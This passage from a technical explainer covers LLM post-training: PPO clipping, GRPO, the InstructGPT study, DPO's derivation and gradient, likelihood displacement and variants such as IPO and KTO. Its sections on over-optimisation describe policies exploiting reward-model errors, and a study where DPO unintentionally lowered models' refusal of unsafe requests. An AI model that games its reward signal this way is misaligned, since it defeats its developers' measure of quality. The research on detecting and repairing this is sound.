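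L = E[min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ)]

Aₜ is the advantage at token t. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. Training maximises L, so code that minimises a loss uses −L.

Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13. Its ratio is 1.3. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, the clipped term stays at 1.2 times the advantage however much higher the ratio goes, so the token gets no further push. The minimum in the formula makes the rule one-sided:

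| Advantage | Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Further push from this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.10 to 0.13 | 1.3 | None |
| Positive | 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.7 | Up |
| Negative | 0.10 to 0.13 | 1.3 | Down |
| Negative | 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.7 | None |

Clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the right direction, but keeps the gradient that corrects a move in the wrong direction. It isn't a hard limit, because all tokens share the model's parameters and updates for other tokens can still push this token's probability ratio past 1.2.

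Schulman and colleagues compared several versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, with results scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty between successive policies averaged 0.74, and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. They chose these tasks because running them needed little compute. Language models are a very different setting, but Ouyang and colleagues kept the value of 0.2.

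The clip is based on how much a token's probability has changed since the current batch began. When the next batch begins, 0.13 becomes the new baseline, and the token's probability can rise to 0.156 before the clip applies again. Many small changes could therefore move the policy far from the fixed reference model, and the KL penalty in the reward discourages that.

For InstructGPT, each batch had 512 answers. The code split them into eight groups of 64, took one step on each group and then discarded the batch. The whole run used 256,000 answers in about 500 batches, with roughly eight answers for each prompt.

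### Four models with PPO, three with GRPO

The table shows what each network does and which ones change during training:

| Model | Job | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Trained | Trained |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores each answer | Frozen | Frozen |
| Value network | Predicts the reward | Trained | Absent |

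Published counts of the models used in training vary. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts three for PPO, and Lambert describes GRPO as reducing three copies of the language model to two. Both counts leave out the reward model. The saving from GRPO is large either way, because the value network it removes is typically as big as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

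GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for its maths model, replaces the value network's prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers score 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.49, so their advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the clipped update works as in PPO. GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

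GRPO requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 answers per question, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. GRPO also lacks the value network's token-by-token predictions, so training penalises a good opening when the ending is bad. Scoring each reasoning step separately restores some of that detail, and in DeepSeek's tests it worked better than scoring only the finished answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the score differences. If the four answers had scored 1.018, 1.010, 1.006 and 1.006, their advantages would be the same as before, although differences that small may be only error in the reward model. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero.

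### The InstructGPT study

InstructGPT combined these components for general instructions in 2022. Earlier projects had used human feedback to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and models that summarise text. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts as part of the test.

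Labellers wrote the first prompts because people using GPT-3 seldom typed instructions. OpenAI then let customers try early versions of InstructGPT and collected their prompts, removing personal information and keeping at most 200 per user. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts for SFT, while customers supplied 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for PPO. Nearly half of the customers' requests were for generated text, such as a story, and over 96% of the data was in English.

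During SFT, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one epoch, which is usually a sign to stop. But longer training improved the models' reward scores and labeller ratings, so the team trained its SFT models for 16 epochs and chose among them by reward score. PPO started from a separate two-epoch SFT run with some pretraining text mixed in.

One reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the reward for policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute.

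Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Much of InstructGPT's lead came from SFT, so a comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model better measures what reinforcement learning added. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time.

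The labellers who supplied the training data might have preferred InstructGPT because it reflected their own habits, so the researchers also hired a separate group who had supplied none. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. These customers had written their prompts for InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tested prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

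On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more when told to be offensive. It showed no clear improvement on two tests of social bias.

Some of InstructGPT's faults seem to come from the labels. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions to labellers to reward humility led the reward model to score hedged answers higher. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such questions in the training data.

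The next table gives scores for the skills that InstructGPT lost in training. All scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, prompted without examples. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
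| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the remedy, which became the final InstructGPT. Alongside each PPO update, the code also raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, adding a third term to the objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ, set to 27.8, is the weight given to that text. Adding this term recovered most of what PPO had lost in reading comprehension and translation, and left labellers' preferences almost unchanged. It helped little on DROP, where SFT had already caused most of the decline.

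The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty instead on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to as much as 2, 100 times its normal value. The lost skills did not fully return, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on answers to the training prompts, while those skills involved other kinds of text.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

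Over-optimisation happens because reinforcement learning searches for answers that score higher than any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores for such answers are less reliable.

Gao and colleagues measured this using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a substitute for human judgement. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The optimisation methods were PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, without training the policy.

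The proxy's score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20, has dropped to 0.79 at 100, and falls below the starting policy's score at about 148. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

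One of their examples shows what the proxy rewarded. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy was a small model with 12 million parameters:

| Answers sampled | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A swirling tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

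Single questions are erratic, as the pothole shows, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

Bigger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the damage from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

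At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Two kinds of error in the proxy can explain the curves. The first is random noise. If half of the variation in proxy scores is noise, a policy that gains 2 points on the proxy gains only 1 in reality, because it partly favours answers that the proxy overrates by chance. Under simple assumptions, noise alone would slow the improvement but never reverse it. The second is error on answers unlike the reward model's training data, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of the fall. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point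 where it helps.

The gold standard in this study was a reward model trained the same way as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that human judges would notice. The experiment also does not cover mistakes in the human labels. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than these curves show.

### Later findings

The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality, and found that the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

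Overoptimisation can also occur with a handwritten reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model rewarded for surface features of good answers. On 84 held-out questions, these features became more common while accuracy fell. The reward did not penalise declining to commit, so vague answers were the best strategy. The test is small, but it measures performance against real correct answers, whereas Gao's experiments used a reward model for this.

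A fall isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answers does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation is likely to find.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With K as the allowed KL divergence and M as the number of comparisons, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

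√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is far below log M, a larger K would improve the policy further, while if it is far above, the policy mostly uses the extra freedom to exploit the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a simplified model. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

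Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the achievable gain slowly. Where data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by only about 12%. The tests used best-of-n and a related way of reweighting answers, so how well the rule predicts the result of a PPO run is still unknown.

Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, so that its training data again matches what the policy writes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao's formula predicts that k rounds of this add b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Consistent with this, DeepSeek ran two rounds for its maths model, keeping 10% of the old data in each retraining, and got most of the improvement from the first. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)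 also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink from round to round.

### Detecting it during a run

The two curves that developers usually watch, reward and KL divergence, don't show the decline. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both can look healthy throughout, and that teams often omit a separate evaluation or run it only on the final model. Several other readings help:

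| Reading | Typical course during over-optimisation | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model in training | Keeps rising | Only that the optimiser works |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Keeps rising, or levels off under a strong penalty | How far the policy has moved |
| Score from a separate reward model | Rises, then stalls or falls | An early warning, unless the two models share errors |
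| Human choice between current and earlier answers | Stops favouring the current ones | The most direct evidence of a decline |
| Length and repetition of answers | Often increase | Which flaw the policy may be exploiting |

A second reward model takes little enough compute to run on every saved version of the policy. It should differ from the first in its training data and preferably in its base model, since a near-copy would give high scores to the same mistakes. People can then compare a few versions from around the point where the two models' scores diverge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks for the final system.

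In Gao's experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence when trained against the same reward model. A team could therefore find the peak with a small policy and stop a larger one near that divergence, provided the reward model and training method stay the same. Best-of-n peaks at a much smaller divergence than reinforcement learning, so the figure does not apply to it.

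## DPO: learning from comparisons without a reward model

On paper, the RLHF objective has an exact solution, and DPO uses that solution to train the policy on the comparisons directly.

### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective favours the policy with the highest average, over its own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a search for the lowest average of

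log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β = log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, because over all possible answers it adds up to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

instead of one. Dividing it by Z(x) makes it a distribution and leaves over a term, −log Z(x), that is the same for every policy. The rest of the average is the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is

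π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model could give only three answers to the question about the sky. The table shows the best policy for two values of β, rounded to two places:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is blue. | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| It is grey. | 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
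| It is green. | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A smaller β takes more probability from "green". "Blue" and "grey" have equal rewards, so they keep their original ratio of 5 to 3.

With a real model nobody can compute Z(x). A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ answers of ten tokens each, and the sum runs over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

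r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm of the predicted preference as in reward-model training, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r:

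L = −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β times the log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They also prove that any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written in this form after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. This addition changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

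DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on the preference model being right. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that human preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. They also note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the solution, not during training. In practice that solution may not exist, because most datasets hold one label per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the chosen answer's lead becomes.

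### The gradient

Writing r̂(y) for the implicit reward, the gradient is

∇L = −β σ(r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c)) [∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)]

A training step moves against the gradient of the DPO loss, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c)) in the gradient is a weight between 0 and 1. It exceeds one half when the implicit reward r̂ is higher for the rejected answer, and approaches zero when r̂ is much higher for the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

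The next table works through one pair with β = 0.1. Outcomes A and B are two places where training might take the policy.

| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −45 | −42 | −47 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −48 | −50 | −55 |
| Implicit reward of the chosen answer | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected answer | 0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
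| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

At the start, the policy is the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. In outcome A, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 3 relative to the reference model, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 2. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. If the scaled margin were −0.5, the weight would be 0.62.

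"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training moves them to −55 and −45. The margin is 1, which counts as a correct ranking, but the policy still makes the rejected answer about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. DPO can therefore fit its training pairs while the model still writes the rejected kind of answer.

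### Likelihood displacement

Outcome B has the same loss as outcome A, even though the chosen answer's probability falls to 14% of its value under the reference model in B and rises to 20 times that value in A. The probability lost in B has to go to other answers, and the loss contains no term for them.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

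It may seem odd that a step containing an upward push on the chosen answer can lower its probability. The cause is that the answers share parameters. A language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and obtains each token's logit by multiplying that vector with the token's own output vector. Suppose the chosen answer is "No", the rejected answer is "Never", and training changes only the hidden vector. DPO then moves it in the direction of No's output vector minus Never's. With invented two-number vectors, that difference is (0, 2), and a step of (0, 1) has these effects:

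| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 1) | +1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Never | (3, −1) | −1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−3, 2) | +2 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The first number represents the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share. It cancels in the subtraction, so nothing in the step favours a negative answer, and "Yes" happens to gain most from what remains.

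Razin and colleagues produced this result in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every case they report. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. Training on "Yes" over "No", words with opposite meanings, also made "Yes" less likely, but the tokens that gained probability were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

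In a second experiment, with more serious results, the researchers tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. If both answers refused or both complied, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

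### Pushing down unlikely answers

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect, which does not require the chosen and rejected answers to be similar. Once the two answers diverge, their tokens follow different contexts, so DPO only lowers the probability of the rejected token at each later position in the rejected answer. Lowering a token's log-probability raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

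Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the probability of the last one. A step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token could lose at most 0.01, so most of the first token's gain, about 0.09, came from the two middle tokens.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they also tracked the sequence made of the most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen answers had risen during SFT. The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, and such a peaked distribution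 may be one reason some models repeat phrases after DPO.

The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable, which is common when people or other models wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, also traces the effect to rejected answers that the model could already distinguish from good ones. Ren and Sutherland consider this a reason why pairs sampled from the policy work better.

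Razin's refusal experiment shows a limit of that advice, because its pairs came from the model being trained. Sampling from the policy makes improbable rejected answers rarer. But if the policy already behaves fairly well, sampling also produces many pairs of near-identical answers, and their similarity causes displacement.

### When a falling probability is harmless

A fall in the chosen answers' probability is often not a fault. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* argues that some fall is unavoidable in the standard procedure, where SFT first trains the reference model on the chosen answers. Those answers then resemble the reference model's own samples, so their average log-ratio is close to −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This value is zero when the policy matches the reference model and negative otherwise, so any move away from the reference model lowers it.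 In the study's summarisation tests, quality at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen further.

Razin and colleagues agree that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. The probability that one summary loses can move to thousands of other acceptable wordings, whereas the main alternative to a refusal is to comply.

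### Repairs

Razin and colleagues derived a score for finding harmful pairs before training. H_c is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the chosen answer, and H_r the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The team trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and the chosen answers' probability always fell more with higher-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. Computing the scores takes one pass over the data.

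| Repair | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length | Refusal rates rose in Razin's experiment | Discards most of the data: keeping 5% or 15% of the pairs worked, keeping more did not |
| Add an SFT loss on the chosen answer | Refusal rates no longer fell | They rose less than with filtering |
| Run SFT on both answers before DPO | After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the result to ordinary DPO 69% of the time and Claude 60% | First teaches the model the rejected answers |

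The last fix, from Ren and Sutherland, makes rejected answers more probable before DPO, so that pushing them down causes less squeezing. Before DPO, both judges slightly preferred the model without the fix, as one would expect. This fix seems a poor choice where rejected answers are dangerous.

Another proposal, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), reduces how strongly training pushes down the probability of the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimiser that favours flatter regions.

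### Reading the training logs

Displacement can't be detected from the loss, as outcomes A and B show. The original DPO code, which Lambert reproduces, also returns the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, which should be plotted separately. Both start at zero. If the chosen reward falls below zero while the margin grows, the chosen answers have become less likely than they were under the reference model. Dividing the chosen reward by β gives the size of the fall as a log-ratio, which is −2 for a reward of −0.2 and β = 0.1.

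The plot doesn't show which answers gained probability. To find out, a developer has to sample answers from saved versions of the policy, especially on prompts where the opposite of the chosen answer would do harm. Tracking the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens, as Ren and Sutherland did, shows whether the distribution is collapsing onto a few sequences.

### Settings

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. These values allow the best policy to move far from the reference model. If labellers prefer one answer 77% of the time, the rewards differ by 1.2, and the best policy separates the two log-ratios by 1.2/β, which is 12 with β = 0.1 and 40 with β = 0.03. Even with β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one become about 160,000 times what they were under the reference model.

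DPO also needs a low learning rate. According to Lambert, the method caught on only after developers had found suitable data and settings, particularly "surprisingly low learning rates". A likely reason is that DPO can keep lowering a rejected answer's log-probability without limit. SFT's updates shrink as a token's probability approaches one, but in DPO only the weight on each pair slows the decline. With β = 0.1, that weight does not drop to 1% until the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's by about 46.

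The reference model, normally the SFT model, also affects the result. Ren and Sutherland found that the probabilities fell further during DPO after a longer SFT stage. Raheja and Pochhi add that the implicit reward is unreliable for answers that have very low probability under the reference model, because the reward formula divides by that probability.

The reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. Because it is frozen and the pairs are fixed, its log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and store two numbers per pair. Lambert puts the reduction in peak memory at 50%, though it should be smaller when the optimiser's data for the policy take up much of the memory. PPO doesn't allow this because the policy keeps generating new answers during training, and their log-probabilities under the reference model can't be computed in advance.

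### Chosen and rejected quality

Pan and colleagues tested which half of a pair matters more. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and gave each prompt five answers, which a separate reward model ranked. They then varied one half of the pair and held the other fixed. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers that corrects for length. The SFT model scored 12.7.

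| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback, 41,633 prompts | Open Assistant 2, 4,603 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9. A better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two, so further tests separated these effects. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical, while better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 when the gap was nearly constant.

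Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. With the Open Assistant data, every version of DPO lowered the model's score for following precise instructions, from 74.3 before training to between 66.5 and 72.7. A reward model did all the ranking, so "best" means ranked highest by that reward model.

Pan and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a formula. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

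π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are an answer's frequencies among the chosen and the rejected answers. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of 1,024 before rescaling. Replacing one kind of bad answer with another changes the ratio mostly where π_w is already small, and the policy seldom writes such answers anyway.

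If the chosen answers matter this much, SFT on them alone should do nearly as well as DPO, and on AlpacaEval 2 it did. The SFT model scored 35.8 after further SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers, compared with 36.5 after DPO on the best and worst. But DPO did better on truthfulness (62.2 to 57.1) and on following precise instructions (77.4 to 74.1), so the rejected answers seem to contribute something that a chat benchmark doesn't measure. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the push towards chosen answers from the push against rejected ones, and found that the push against rejected answers had its clearest effect late in training, on material unlike the training data. The paper suggests that this push may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

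The source of the pairs mattered too. Replacing 10% of the UltraFeedback data with answers sampled from the model raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain, and truthfulness fell by about two points with the better chosen answers.

These experiments leave out disagreement among labellers. DPO treats all the labellers' preferences as if they came from one person. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that this skews the model towards the majority's preferences, and describe variants that model groups of labellers separately or train for the group that the policy serves worst.

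### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found over-optimisation in tests of DPO and two related losses. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates against human-written summaries rose and then fell. Most runs with a small β performed best after a quarter of an epoch and got worse with further training.

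The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and began to decline almost immediately. Its implicit reward also tracked answer length more closely than the larger models' did. The researchers suspect that a model with little capacity relies on simple features of the data, of which length is the simplest. A length penalty changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

The cause probably differs from the one Gao and colleagues identified in RLHF, where the reward model scores unfamiliar answers inaccurately. DPO's pairs fix the relative probability of only a few answers per prompt, so many policies, including bad ones, fit the pairs equally well. The RLHF formula fits the DPO curves, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fits them about as well, so the match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

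Among models of the same size, the win rate had no clear relation to the usual training statistics, namely the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. Developers can instead save several versions of the model within the first epoch and compare their answers.

### Variants

Most DPO variants change one part of the loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with (margin − 1)², so training aims for a fixed margin instead of an unlimited one. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, and treats gains and losses asymmetrically, as people tend to. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token to counter the bias towards length, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set margin. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)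 also drops the reference model. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a term that compares the odds of the two answers, which merges SFT and preference training into one stage.

The choice of algorithm can matter in particular respects. In the summarisation study, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO with the same β and over-optimised less, as its fixed target would suggest. KTO is the obvious candidate when users leave only thumbs up or down. For overall quality, however, Lambert judges the choice "far less important than the initial model and the data used", citing among others the 2025 comparison *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms Are a Blur*. Pan and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. With the same loss and the same UltraFeedback prompts, their results ranged from 25.8 to 36.5 depending on which answers were used in the pairs.

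## The three updates worked on one example

Every SFT, DPO or RLHF update is a weighted sum of gradients of log-probabilities. A training step moves the parameters in the direction

Σᵢ wᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where yᵢ is an answer to prompt xᵢ and wᵢ is its weight. A positive weight makes the answer more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. The methods differ in where the answers come from and what sets the weights:

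| Method | Answers in the sum | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations, fixed before training | 1 |
| DPO | Both answers of each pair, fixed before training | +βs for the chosen answer, −βs for the rejected one |
| RLHF | Fresh samples from the policy | The advantage of each answer, positive or negative |

Here s is the factor in the DPO gradient that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. In PPO, the weight equals the advantage only on the first step of a batch. Later steps multiply the advantage by the probability ratio, and clipping sets some weights to zero.

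### One step on three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The policy has one logit for each whole answer, so changing one logit doesn't change the other two. Real models share parameters between answers, which adds effects such as likelihood displacement.

The gradient of log π(A) is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 for A's own logit, −0.50 for B's and −0.30 for C's. With A as the demonstration, an SFT step of size 1 changes the logits by exactly these amounts. Adding a number to a logit multiplies that answer's probability by e to the power of that number, before rescaling:

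- A: 0.20 × e^0.80 = 0.445
- B: 0.50 × e^−0.50 = 0.303
- C: 0.30 × e^−0.30 = 0.222

The total is 0.971, and dividing by it gives 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

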